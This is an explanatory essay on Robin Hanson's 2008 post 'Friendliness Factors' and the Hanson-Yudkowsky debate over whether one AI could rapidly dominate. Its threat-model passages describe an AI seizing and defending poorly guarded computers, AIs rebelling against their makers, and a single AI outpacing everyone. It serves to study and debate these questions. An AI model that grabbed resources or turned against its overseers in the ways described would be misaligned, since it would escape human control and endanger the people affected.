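# Robin Hanson's "Friendliness Factors" (2008): What Lets One Competitor Dominate the Next Big Innovation

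## What the post asks and what "friendliness" means in it

"Friendliness Factors" is a short post by the economist Robin Hanson, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 16 November 2008. Hanson asks what decides how far the best competitor in a round of innovation outdoes the others, and he lists fifteen factors that widen or narrow the gap. Friendliness matters here because people who have fallen far behind have to care how the winner will treat them. The post is not a guide to making artificial intelligence (AI) kind, although its title suggests one.

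Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. His chief opponent on the blog Overcoming Bias was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the nonprofit Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both men were main contributors to Overcoming Bias, which was a group blog until LessWrong was founded in 2009 and then became Hanson's own, according to the Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias*. In late 2008 they argued there, in a long series of posts, over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they nicknamed "foom". MIRI collected the exchange in a free e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "Friendliness Factors" is the fourth chapter.

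Two days after the post, Hanson summed up his and Yudkowsky's positions in "Setting the Stage". Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on how to make it "friendly". They differed modestly over which kind would come first. Hanson expected emulations, which are software copies of real human brains, while Yudkowsky expected programs written by hand. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it at less than 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10 percent. In his printed reply, Yudkowsky doesn't comment on that figure, but he credits the general idea to I. J. Good, who had written of an "intelligence explosion" before him.

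### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson came to his question through an imaginary company, which he described in "Fund UberTool?", posted on 12 November. He says there that one type of tool "aids" another when people use the first to improve the second. Aid can run in a circle, as when better lathes help make better drills, which in turn help make better lathes. If the circle is short and each tool helps the next one a lot, the whole set improves fast. Hanson calls this a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms die down quickly, and he counts no more than three in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

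UberTool Corp believes it has found the tools for another storm of mutual improvement and asks a venture capitalist for money. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. It plans to stay hidden until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the invention would have to be on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought farming too low a standard. He would also distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows, because he thought people who really believed in such an invention would not talk that way.

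The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another, then led a skilled team in that work for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Hanson credits Engelbart with never suggesting that his team might take over the world. But in the 1960s it would have been hard to find a better candidate for an UberTool.

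Hanson writes in *Friendly Teams* (2008) that Engelbart's team displaced nobody, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and dispersed. Its tools had not made its members radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubts that they lacked some key insight, and he thinks a trip forward in time to see modern software would have made little difference. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, which a team working in private does not have. Some people fear that a small team of AI minds, or a single mind, will rapidly improve itself and take over the world. Hanson asks why that should be any more plausible than UberTool.

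One failed team is weak evidence for a general rule, and this one ran out of money. The case is more useful for separating the storm of improving tools from the success of the team that starts it, which the UberTool story treats as one thing. Tools like Engelbart's did spread through the economy and help engineers build better ones, so something like the storm arrived, but it left his team no richer or stronger than anyone else. Yudkowsky accepted these facts but argued that the reason was that too little of what the team produced increased its own ability to improve.

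*Friendly Teams* also introduces the word "friendly." If a group with such a head start might have displaced everybody else, Hanson asks, shouldn't the rest of the world have worried about how friendly it was? He uses the word in its everyday sense. Small teams have at times gained sudden power, and the people around them have judged them as people usually judge each other.

### How far ahead is the best firm?

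"Friendliness Factors" leaves Engelbart aside and asks a general question. When several firms compete to make the next generation of a product, such as a lawn mower or a cell phone, how much will their products vary in quality relative to cost? Hanson expresses this variation as the margin by which the best firm beats the average firm, the second best, or the worst.

Two leading firms can beat their market's average by the same margin but beat their nearest rivals by different margins. Suppose that four firms make mowers that score 10, 9, 5 and 4, and that in another market the four scores are 10, 6, 6 and 6. The average is 7 in both markets, and the best firm beats it by 3 in both. But the nearest rival is one point behind the leader in the first market and four points behind in the second. The statistical variance is larger in the first market (6.5 against 3), so Hanson's word "variance"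 is best taken loosely, to mean spread in general. For anyone afraid of domination, the margin over the second best probably matters most, because a close rival can still check the leader.

Hanson also shifts from quality variance, which is how much the products differ, to "success variance", which is how much the competitors differ in market share, resources or survival. A slightly better mower might earn its maker a slightly larger share of the market, or nearly all of it, so small differences in quality can accompany very large differences in success.

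Hanson writes that larger variance in success should make competitors worry more that this round of competition will be their last. A firm that loses narrowly can copy the winner and try again, but after a wide loss it may get no second try, and its fate then depends on what the winner wants. He thinks people who fear that outcome should promote whatever reduces the variance. He adds that someone who cared mainly about how well the winner performs would want more variance.

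Hanson and Yudkowsky later debated the same question before a live audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011) gives the motion as the claim that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson attached little weight to the swing, since contrarians usually gain votes in such debates.

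### The quarrel over the title

The first version of Hanson's post closed with advice for people who worried that the next big innovation would be "unfriendly", meaning that it would let one competitor severely dominate all the others. Yudkowsky protested in the comments because he had coined the term "Friendly AI" and given it a different meaning seven years earlier.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, uses the term for the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He includes systems that have advanced far beyond that point, so a designer may not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such safeguards would fail as the AI improved. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the same theory, gives the machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as examples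 of "unFriendly" AI. The capital F marks a technical term, and LessWrong Wiki's *Friendly artificial intelligence* notes that a Friendly AI need not be personable or fun to be with. Researchers have since replaced the phrase with "AI alignment", a change that the Alignment Forum's *Friendly artificial intelligence* dates to around 2015.

Yudkowsky told Hanson that he used "unFriendly" to describe an AI's terminal values, meaning the things it wants for their own sake, and its final behaviour, not its dominance. In his usage, a mind more powerful than any other could be quite Friendly so long as it did not kill people or tell them what to do. He suggested that Hanson might be assuming that whoever holds the stronger position will use it to domineer. Yudkowsky granted that this would be true for many possible sets of goals, but not for goals that count people's unhappiness as a loss. He found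 the post's title needlessly confusing and proposed "Local vs. Global Takeoff" instead. A local takeoff is a very fast rise in ability confined to one AI or project, while in a global takeoff the whole economy rises together.

Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence, though he kept the title. The revised sentence concerns the worry that one competitor will dominate the next big innovation, "forcing you to worry about its 'friendliness'". Hanson had originally used "unfriendly" to mean dominant, but he now gave dominance as the reason to care whether the winner is friendly. Yudkowsky was content with the change. He took the list to be about why, how much and how soon people need to worry about Friendliness, and on that reading he agreed with every factor.

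Hanson was right about the word "friendliness." How far one AI leads the others and whether it is good for people need separate names, because a dominant AI may be benevolent and evenly matched AIs may all be bad for people.

### Friendly projects and friendly products

Hanson supplied his own names on 5 December, in "Friendly Projects vs. Products". He starts with Imperial, a board game in which the players are bankers, although it looks like a game of war between nations. Whoever has lent a nation the most controls it. A player whose nation is threatened can fight or buy control of the attacker. Hanson admires this as a way to reduce conflict, by letting rival groups buy shares in one another.

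He then turns to projects to create new minds, whether AIs or emulations, and separates two issues. Project friendliness is about whether the race will produce winners and losers, and how the winners will treat the losers. Hanson expects the inequality to be moderate and tolerable in most cases. Where it might be larger, projects can merge, share information or buy stakes in each other, and the main obstacle is the distrust found in all human cooperation. Product friendliness is about whether the minds will cooperate with their makers or rebel. Project leaders have good reason to prevent a rebellion, but their incentive weakens if the creatures could be extremely destructive, because a project would then bear a smaller share of the losses from rebellion than it would keep of the gains from obedience. Hanson sees some grounds for regulation in that case, but he expects failure to come mainly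 from poor judgment, with leaders overestimating their control over their creatures.

Hanson wrote that it had not been clear to him which of these was the main concern about "friendly AI". "The second one", Yudkowsky replied, "without the tiniest trace of hesitation".

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed on the second issue. In a paragraph he then added to the post, Hanson said he thought that if every project agreed the danger was serious, they would isolate their creatures, test their values and slow development enough to keep track of it. The main problem would then be the few most overconfident leaders, and he suggested that prediction markets might correct them by producing a consensus people could believe. Yudkowsky agreed that reckless leaders were a danger but held that careful ones would fail as well. An AI might rewrite itself a billion times, he argued, and its values would have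 to be exactly right at the start and survive every rewriting. Nobody had the mathematics to ensure that, and testing could not replace the mathematics, because the situations in which people can test a young AI are unlike those in which a far more powerful one will act. Hanson asked why watching a mind develop slowly through near-human levels should reveal nothing useful about its later values. The exchange as Hanson and Yudkowsky print it ends with that question.

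The fifteen factors belong to the first issue. Both posts describe leaked information, shared standards and rivals who own parts of each other as things that can keep a race from ending too unequally or make an unequal outcome easier to bear. None of the factors concerns whether a mind obeys its makers. Yudkowsky still had reason to take the list seriously, because others could resist a rebellious AI with a small lead but not one with an enormous lead.

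### A revised text

Hanson expanded the post after first publishing it. He had ended the list with an empty sixteenth entry, where he invited readers to name missing factors and promised to add them, and he later told Yudkowsky that he had added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions. The 2013 book prints the longer list with a selection of the comments. When LessWrong reran the debate one post a day, "Friendliness Factors" did not get its own day. *Seq Rerun A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson* links to it as background to his views.

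In some early comments, readers call information leaks factor 7 and shared standards factor 8. These are now 8 and 9, so Hanson must have inserted a factor above them. Another reader's remark about factor 2 fits the present factor 2, so the new one is probably between 3 and 7. The best guess is number 3, "Grab It First", which resembles Yudkowsky's comment about an AI that seizes poorly defended computers and then defends them against other AIs. Number 15, "Network Effects", is almost certainly an addition too, because one reader was surprised that nobody had mentioned the subject. "Anti-Trust" and "Sharing Deals" look like Yudkowsky's suggestions under new names, though only the resemblance supports that guess. So the list was shorter when Yudkowsky said he agreed with all the factors, and some of those added later were probably his own.

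## Hanson's fifteen factors and how each works

In the text that Hanson and Yudkowsky published in 2013, Hanson gives most of the factors a single sentence. He offers no examples, doesn't estimate how much any factor matters, and doesn't sort them. They fall fairly naturally into five groups, which cover what makes the competitors' products differ to begin with, how many competitors there are, how far rivals copy and depend on one another, what a lead is worth to whoever has it, and how far society or the rivals themselves limit the winnings.

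### What makes competitors differ

Resource variance (number 1 on the list) widens the gap between competitors because firms that start with unequal money, staff or equipment tend to make unequal products. Hanson doesn't define resources, and one reader asked whether knowledge of the field and a flexible culture of innovation should count. They probably should, since both affect the product much as money does and are harder for a rival to buy.

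Cumulative advantage (2) is how much earlier wins help a competitor win again. The winner of one round takes more resources, such as revenue, customers or experience, into the next, which widens the gap. A reader objected that this link depends heavily on institutions, because a firm grows only if it captures some of the value it creates, and the reader thought internet firms captured very little. Hanson suspected that it would be better to break the concept into components. That seems right, since a firm that has fallen behind can borrow money but not experience.

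"Grab It First" (3) applies when a resource costs much less to seize and defend than it is worth. The first competitor to take it then gains a further advantage. For example, an AI that seizes and defends a computer keeps other AIs from using it. The cost of defence matters as much as the cost of seizure, because latecomers can take back what the first firm can't hold. A well-run auction leaves little advantage in being first, because the winner pays close to full value. Yudkowsky contrasted resources of this kind with a good design, which several competitors can use at once unless patents prevent it.

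Hanson also expects scores to vary more when competitors work longer before anyone judges the results, or when they spend more (competitor effort, 5). He doesn't explain why, but it's probably because small differences in the rate of progress have more time to add up. If one firm improves its product by 2 percent a month and another by 1 percent, the faster firm is about 13 percent ahead after a year and about 81 percent ahead after five. UberTool's plan to stay hidden until it could enter most industries at once would be an extreme case. But if there is a limit to how good a mower can get, extra years could shrink the gap by giving the slower firm time to reach that limit too.

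A lumpy design (6) is one whose quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. Hanson holds that lumpiness makes quality vary more, and a simple calculation, which is not his, shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a product's quality is the average score of n independent design choices, each equally likely to score plus 1 (good) or minus 1 (bad). The standard deviation, or typical spread around the average, is then 1/√n, which is 0.5 for 4 choices and 0.05 for 400. About one firm in sixteen would get all 4 choices right, but practically none would get all 400 right, because good and bad luck mostly cancel over many choices. Among ten firms, the best would beat the runner-up by an average of about 0.23 with 4 choices and 0.03 with 400.

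The calculation covers only luck. A firm with better engineers will be right more often on every choice, and averaging over many choices does not remove that advantage. One reader supported Hanson's general point by arguing that existing products improve mostly through many very small innovations, which spread through an industry fairly quickly. If so, innovation in mowers and phones is not lumpy, and we would expect no maker to get far ahead of the others.

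### The number of competitors

On competitor count (4), Hanson writes that when there are more competitors, the best one exceeds the second best by less but the average by more. A larger field is more likely to contain someone exceptional, and also someone nearly as good.

Hanson offers no calculation, but one can test the claim by treating each firm's quality as an independent random draw from the same distribution. The table gives expected leads for three distributions. The unit is one standard deviation for the normal distribution (the bell curve), the mean for the exponential, and the lowest possible score for the Pareto, which here has an exponent of 2.

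| Competitors | Normal: lead over the average | Normal: lead over the runner-up | Exponential: lead over the runner-up | Pareto: lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 2.84 |

Both halves of Hanson's claim hold when scores follow a bell curve. Going from 2 to 10 competitors cuts the lead over the runner-up by about half and nearly triples the lead over the average. But the claim about the runner-up depends on thin tails, meaning very high scores become rare quickly. With exponential draws, where high scores become rare more slowly, the lead over the runner-up doesn't change. In the Pareto case, where doubling a high score makes it only four times rarer, the lead over the runner-up more than doubles.

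*The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2016) studies markets in which each buyer's liking for each firm's product is partly random. When there are many firms, the markup a firm can charge over its costs is proportional to the expected gap between the highest and second-highest random draws. If the draws follow a bell curve, going from 10 firms to 1,000 only halves the markup. If their distribution has fatter tails than an exponential, the markup rises as firms enter. The draws represent buyers' tastes rather than product quality, but the mathematics of the gap is the same. So even where Hanson is right that more competitors narrow the gap, they narrow it slowly once there are more than a handful.

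Which tail to expect depends on how the influences on quality combine. Gabaix and colleagues note that many small influences naturally produce a bell curve when they add together. Influences that multiply usually produce a lognormal distribution, which they place among those with fatter tails. The influences on a lawn mower's quality may well mostly add, while those on the output of tools that improve other tools more plausibly multiply. If they do multiply, adding competitors could widen the leader's margin over the runner-up.

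### Copying and dependence

Info leaks (8) are what competitors learn about each other's work. They narrow the gap between competitors because everyone copies the best, so independent draws are a poor model of firms that watch one another. Hanson had given a fuller reason that June in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008). If separate lines of descent can't share information, a new insight spreads mainly by its holders displacing everyone else. Sharing lets the insight spread on its own, so the people who had it first displace fewer others.

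Hanson thinks information has become much leakier over history. One reader objected that Google's page-ranking algorithm and the investor James Harris Simons's trading methods were still secret. Another replied that Google's patent describes the ranking method reasonably well, though many details remain private. Both can be right, because outlines leak more easily than details. A leaked outline helps competitors more when the design is lumpy. It may reveal nearly everything about a product that depends on 4 large choices, but very little about one that depends on 400 small ones. Lumpiness can therefore put one competitor far ahead and also make it easier for others to catch up.

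A reader also proposed the movement of key staff between firms as a separate factor, since staff take their skill and experience with them. Hanson replied that he considered sharing people a way of sharing information. The distinction still seems worth keeping, because a firm that obtains a rival's plans may have no one with the experience to carry them out.

Shared standards (9) narrow the gap mainly by making leaks more useful. A leaked design for a better blade doesn't help a firm much if its mowers can't take that blade. Hanson describes how standards form in "Shared AI Wins", a later post in the debate. A new technology first appears in many incompatible styles, such as steam-powered cars or mail sent through pneumatic tubes. People gradually learn what works and settle on one configuration, and competitors then try smaller variations on it. Those who stick with odd standards tend to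 end up on the margins. Standards therefore also reduce variance directly, by narrowing what firms try, though a firm that chooses the losing standard may do very badly.

One reader noted that car makers benchmark their new models against competitors' and design them to be as similar as possible. The reader suggested that how much variance firms want strongly influences how much there is.

Legal barriers (10) may prevent competitors from sharing standards, information or inputs. Hanson doesn't say whether this widens or narrows the gap between competitors, but anything that blocks copying should widen it. A reader mentioned drug patents, which are roughly the opposite of a shared standard. They widen the gap more by holding competitors back than by improving the owner's product. But patents also spread information, because an inventor has to publish the invention to get one. Rivals learn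 the design at once but can't use it until the patent expires.

Interdependence (7) narrows the gap between a winner and its suppliers, even if nobody copies the winner. When firms need inputs from each other, one firm's gains also benefit the firms that supply it. If a mower company buys its engines from a rival, the rival earns more when the company sells more mowers. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson applies the idea to Britain, which started the industrial revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. He thinks the change is better understood as happening to the whole region than to Britain alone. Interdependence protects suppliers only while the winner needs them. A mower company that learns to make its own engines can grow without enriching the rival.

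### What a lead is worth

Interdependence changes how rewards are distributed, but not how much better the leader's mower is. Hanson likewise shifts from variance in quality at the start of the post to variance in success at the end, but he doesn't spell out how one turns into the other. Quality sensitivity, niche density and network effects link the two, because they determine how much success a given lead in quality will bring.

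On quality sensitivity (14), Hanson writes only that demand or success may be very sensitive to quality or not very sensitive, without saying which makes dominance more likely. High sensitivity makes the same difference in quality produce a larger difference in success. Suppose two firms make mowers of quality 10 and 9, and their market shares are proportional to quality raised to some power. At a power of 1, the better firm gets 53 percent of the market. At a power of 10 it gets 74 percent, and at a power of 50 it gets over 99 percent. High sensitivity may later widen the gap in quality as well, if the leader works harder to defend its larger market share and the other firm gives up on catching up.

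Hanson defines quality relative to cost, so a firm that makes the same mower for less counts as better, and buyers who care only about price will all go to it. One reader overlooked this in suggesting that when purchasers care more about low cost, improving the product becomes less profitable and variance falls.

Niche density (13) narrows the gap in survival between competitors, because those that can each adapt to a different niche may all survive. For example, the best mower for golf courses need not drive out the best mower for small gardens.

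A reader used this to object to the whole setup. The post assumes that firms try to win a common race, the reader argued, but firms typically try to get away from their competitors, and innovation very often consists of finding a new niche and dominating it. Economic theory partly supports the reader. In Harold Hotelling's model of how firms position their products, as Callander, Lambert and Matouschek (2023) describe it, firms move as far apart as possible to soften competition, and each newcomer enters beyond the edge of the existing market. But that model leaves out innovation. Callander and colleagues argue that innovation changes where firms choose to enter, because some new products succeed and others fail. Moving away from everyone else becomes a gamble, so a firm may prefer to stay near something that already works.

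Niches also protect weaker firms only while the leader's product works poorly in other niches. A better typewriter threatens other typewriter makers, but cheap computers threatened the makers of typewriters, calculators and filing cabinets all at once. UberTool would be dangerous for the same reason, since it plans to enter most industries.

With network effects (15), users may prefer to use the same product as others, regardless of its quality. Hanson again doesn't say whether this widens or narrows the gap. One reader thought network effects had often produced a single dominant player, such as Microsoft, and might also explain the dominance of English and perhaps even of the genetic code. The reader considered counting them as cumulative advantage but thought the mechanism was different. The winner's product becomes more valuable to each customer because other customers use it, whether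 or not the winner has more resources. Network effects therefore tend to widen the gap in success while weakening its link to quality, since an early lead or luck can make the worse product win.

Yet a dominant design can also spread information. A reader pointed out that when everyone uses one design, everyone can understand and apply what others learn about it, so one firm's total dominance can create a field where success varies little. The two observations are compatible because the effect depends on who owns the standard. Nobody owns English, so its dominance puts no publisher ahead of the rest. When a company owns the dominant operating system, the many firms writing programs for it may be evenly matched with one another, but not with the owner.

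### Collective restraints

Anti-trust (11) is Hanson's term for social coordination that prevents a few competitors from winning too much. It narrows the gap in success without necessarily affecting quality. In his comment on "trust-busting", Yudkowsky adds that the competitors together, or an outside force, may try to cap power or market share or to outlaw certain structures, and that their success depends on how well they can monitor and how effectively and quickly they can enforce. Speed may be the weakest point, because a court case that takes years does little to restrain a company that needs months, rather than decades, to dominate its market.

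Sharing deals (12) can both raise and lower variance, and Hanson doesn't say which effect is larger. If firms own big shares in each other, form a cooperative or simply share values, they may mind less when others win. They can then tolerate more variance, but they will also share more information, which reduces it. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100 and each owns 40 percent of the other. The loser receives 40 percent of the winner's value, but the winner gets part of that back through its own 40 percent stake in the loser. Once the claims are settled, the winner's outside shareholders have about 71.4 and the loser's about 28.6, so the gap shrinks from 100 to about 43 without any change in either product.

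Yudkowsky added that competitors are more likely to share information if they hold similar values and think in terms of gradual payoffs, and less likely if they think of being first to reach "the Holy Grail". He used this to explain why Engelbart was more willing to share the mouse with fellow scientists than AI projects with different values would be to cooperate. He also mentioned compacts, in which competitors can create and keep an agreement to share the proceeds of risky ventures. Such agreements are harder to keep than to create. A winner with a modest lead still has to answer to courts and shareholders, but one with an overwhelming lead may not, so both anti-trust and sharing deals are least reliable in the case that worries people most.

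The two restraints can also conflict. Regulators who want to stop a few firms from winning too much are often suspicious of competitors that own parts of one another or exchange plans, so anti-trust law can act as one of the legal barriers that Hanson lists separately.

### Hanson's advice

Hanson advises people who fear domination to promote whatever reduces success variance, which is easier to do for some factors than for others. Few people can do much about how lumpy a design is or how many niches a market has. Leaks, standards, legal barriers and cross-ownership are easier to change deliberately, and most of Hanson's later suggestions in the debate concern them. One reader doubted that any of this would help much, arguing that people should fear irreversible damage, which a whole economy of competing players can cause just as a single winner can.

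The table above shows why Hanson adds the caveat that anyone who cares mainly about the winner's performance should want more variance. Under the bell curve, the best of ten firms is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so doubling the standard deviation doubles the winner's expected lead over the average firm. But this is a reason to want variance in quality, while the advice concerns variance in success. Someone could consistently want mowers to vary widely in quality and also want to limit how much the maker of the best one gains. Sharing deals and interdependence come closest to allowing both. Leaks and standards make the two harder to combine, because they protect the losers by making the products more alike.

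## Yudkowsky's case that improvements stay with whoever makes them

Yudkowsky accepted every factor on Hanson's list but added some of his own. In their published exchange, he said he focused mostly on two of these, structure variance and recursivity, and on how cumulative advantage builds on itself. He thought they explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. He expected them to be far stronger for AI than for lawn mowers, so he could agree with the list and still expect one AI to leave all the others behind.

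### The factors he added

Structure variance is how much the competitors' product designs differ. Yudkowsky says it acts much like resource variance and may work against shared standards. Two makers of petrol mowers can both fit a better carburettor, but a maker of electric mowers has no use for one. Differences in structure therefore make the competitors' results vary more and the best result harder to copy.

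Recursivity is how fast a competitor's output becomes a resource, or a new structure, for its own next round. A mower company has almost none, because a better mower doesn't help anyone design mowers. A company that writes programming tools has some, since its programmers can use each version to write the next.

Of his other additions, rivalness is close to "Grab It First". Shared values and smooth payoffs, like sharing deals, make competitors more willing to share information. Hanson later warned in "Total Tech Wars" that beliefs about payoffs can be self-fulfilling. If one powerful group thinks the winner will take everything, it stops sharing, and the others then have to treat the race the same way.

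Yudkowsky also named four factors that he said other people stress. Trust-busting and compacts correspond roughly to Hanson's anti-trust and sharing deals. Ambition matters because competitors that don't want a superior position probably won't achieve one. He didn't think a lack of ambition explained Engelbart's case, since Engelbart would have failed even if he had tried to follow UberTool's plan. The fourth factor is reproduction. Successful competitors may divide and differentiate into a clade, or family of related descendants, where there might have been a single dominant individual. Members of a clade may compete fairly evenly with one another while everyone outside it falls far behind, as other apes have fallen behind humans.

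### Recursivity, brains and Engelbart

Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity. Yudkowsky explains it most clearly using the multiplication factor k from nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For tools, k is how much further improvement each improvement produces. If k is 0.5, the whole chain adds up to only twice the first improvement, and if k is 0.9, ten times. If k is 1 or more, the chain continues until something else stops it.

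Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's k was far below 1. If Engelbart expected better tools to make writers 20 percent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2 percent. The hard part of writing is finding good ideas, and that happens in parts of the brain that a computer mouse doesn't help. Engelbart's team also produced very little of the technology it used. If a group makes only 1 percent of the progress it depends on, a 50 percent improvement in its own work speeds up that progress by just 0.5 percent. Even a 50 percent gain that led to a further 10 percent and then 1 percent would total only about 67 percent, too little to compete with an outside world that has a thousand times as many brains.

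Yudkowsky thought human evolution went differently because one change made the next more useful. He guessed that modelling other minds led to modelling one's own, then to language and politics, which in turn rewarded cleverness. He also thought that chimpanzees could not share in the gains, because explaining an idea to a chimpanzee takes more effort than the chimpanzee's contribution would be worth. Hanson agreed that the boundary between species had stopped useful genes from spreading, but asked what would stop future innovations from spreading by imitation, as they do among humans.

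Comparing human brains with Engelbart can't show whether strong feedback or a barrier to copying mattered more, because the two cases differ in both respects. Brains had strong feedback and other species couldn't copy them, while Engelbart had weak feedback and anyone could adopt his tools.

Hanson wrote that he saw no more cumulative advantage in AIs than in human tool teams. He and Yudkowsky later argued over what "recursion" meant. Yudkowsky's mathematical version starts with a quantity that grows over time, y = F(t), and replaces it with dy/dt = F(y), so that the current level sets the speed of growth. Steady growth, y = t, then becomes exponential growth, and exponential growth becomes a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. He added that an AI need not take off, because a loop with flat or bounded output can stall indefinitely. Hanson objected that a system either fits this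 definition or doesn't, so Engelbart couldn't have been "insufficiently" recursive. Yudkowsky then offered a practical test, asking whether giving the chip maker Intel far more computing power would speed up its progress tremendously or only slightly. Hanson didn't see where to draw the line.

He also doubted that a strong loop would be enough. He wrote that growing economies contain dozens of factors that speed one another up, and that together they have usually produced ordinary exponential growth.

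### Why an AI's gains might not spread

Yudkowsky turned to sharing in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", posted on 3 December. He described the future he thought Hanson expected, and admitted that he might have it wrong. In that future, many specialised AIs, none of them better than a person at everything, would trade knowledge and skills. The AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy would then improve together, and the gains would reach suppliers and partners worldwide.

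Yudkowsky doubted that AIs would specialize in this way. A biologist relies on general abilities that are useful in many other jobs, so he expected any AI that could replace a biologist to be able to learn those jobs too. Building an AI that could only do biology would be like having a global economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. If he was right, each AI could do most of its own thinking and would have less reason to buy it from others.

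Yudkowsky argued that AIs would also find it difficult to trade what they learn. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so they in effect think in different languages, even if they run the same code. They can match their apple concepts by looking at the same apple, but they need a special language to share the ideas built on them. This is much harder if the AIs have different designs. Yudkowsky noted that a programmer in 2008 could get a database of chess games but not a ready-made database of what another program had learned from them. It was easier to repeat the learning from the raw examples, and cheaper computing would make that easier still.

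The same barrier applies to improvements in code. An AI can rewrite its own code, but the change may not fit a rival with a different design. Yudkowsky allowed that a major new algorithm might be worth selling. But the buyer would need to understand the algorithm well enough to build it into itself, and an AI able to do that could already do AI theory. He expected explosive self-improvement to begin by the time AIs reached that level, if not earlier, so one AI might be far ahead before trade became easy. He made an exception for AIs designed to trade with each other, and thought superintelligences would probably manage to translate between their designs.

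This was a fair description of AI in 2008, though developers now share much more of their designs. Yudkowsky also gives little weight to what engineers can copy. Even if two AIs can't exchange concepts, the engineers on one project can read the other's papers, hire its staff and rebuild its best idea in their own code. The barrier between AIs matters most once AIs, rather than people, do most of the research.

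### Hanson's case for sharing

Hanson answered in "Shared AI Wins" that Yudkowsky was judging by visionaries, who naturally take incompatible approaches, while commercial programmers try much harder to match standards and share sources. He said the point of Cyc, a project to give a computer a large store of common-sense knowledge, was that academic researchers neglect sharing because they would rather write papers than make real systems. He argued that loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that share and accumulate improvements. If brain emulations came first, he added, they might give AI developers another shared base to build on.

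This stemmed from a disagreement about what makes a mind capable. Hanson distinguishes a system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content (its many small, modular features). He thought an AI would need an enormous amount of content, as a cell or a developed economy does, and that no single project could produce it all. Yudkowsky asked whether a baby doesn't simply take in raw data. Hanson replied that babies inherit a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that parents direct their attention and tell them things. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need some of this at the start but thought it could work out much of the rest itself. At the end of the debate, he wrote that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and that architecture is mostly about deep insights.

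In "Wrapping Up", Hanson asked how many such insights there could be. Twenty in a row, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it about a million times more effective. He called that "nowhere near enough", because he thought taking over the world would require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky expected an AI to need two to six orders of magnitude to get from the critical point to advanced nanotechnology, and expected further growth after that. A factor of a million is six orders of magnitude, so by Yudkowsky's estimate Hanson's twenty insights would be enough to reach advanced nanotechnology. Neither man had good evidence on how many insights remained or how quickly an AI could find them.

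Hanson had raised the problem of sharing two years earlier on a mailing list, in response to a draft by Yudkowsky on AI and global risk. *Two draft papers* (Hanson, 2006) proposes that, in general, when knowledge accumulates in many small compatible pieces, growth happens in the largest system that can share them. For genes that system is mainly the species, and for human knowledge it is everyone who can talk, copy and trade. An AI would improve in isolation only if it found a far more effective way of producing knowledge and could share that knowledge internally far more easily than with outsiders.

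He points out that people already share ideas within their own heads much more easily than with anyone else. Yet most of the innovations a person uses come from other people, because one person invents so little compared with the whole economy. An advantage in internal sharing "would have to be enormous" to change this. In a community of a million equally inventive people, for example, each member gains more from the others than from their own work as long as more than about one in a million of the others' ideas reaches them in usable form.

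That calculation holds only while the inventors are roughly equal. An AI that did half of the world's useful research would need only a small advantage in internal sharing to get most of its gains from its own work. Hanson is right that Yudkowsky has to explain how an AI reaches that share from almost nothing while other projects can still learn from it. Yudkowsky answers that the early gains stay private and compound.

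### When does copying keep up?

A simple model, which neither man used, gives the conditions under which each would be right. Suppose one project is ahead of its rivals by some percentage. In each round, the project uses its advantage to increase this lead by a fraction a, and the rivals then close a fraction c of the enlarged lead by copying. Each round therefore multiplies the lead by (1 + a)(1 − c), so the lead grows if c is below a/(1 + a) and shrinks if c is above it.

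If a is 0.5, the threshold for c is 1/3. If the project starts 10 percent ahead and rivals copy a fifth of the lead each round (c = 0.2), the lead grows to about 62 percent after ten rounds. If they copy two fifths (c = 0.4), it shrinks to about 3.5 percent. A fairly small difference in copying therefore decides whether the leader pulls away or the others catch up. Rivals need to copy less when feedback is weaker, only 9 percent a round if a is 0.1. If a is 9, so that the lead grows tenfold each round before any copying, they need to copy 90 percent.

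The barriers Yudkowsky describes between AIs are reasons to expect a low c, and recursivity is a reason to expect a high a. Hanson's points about content and standards suggest the reverse. So both men can accept every factor on the list and still expect opposite outcomes.

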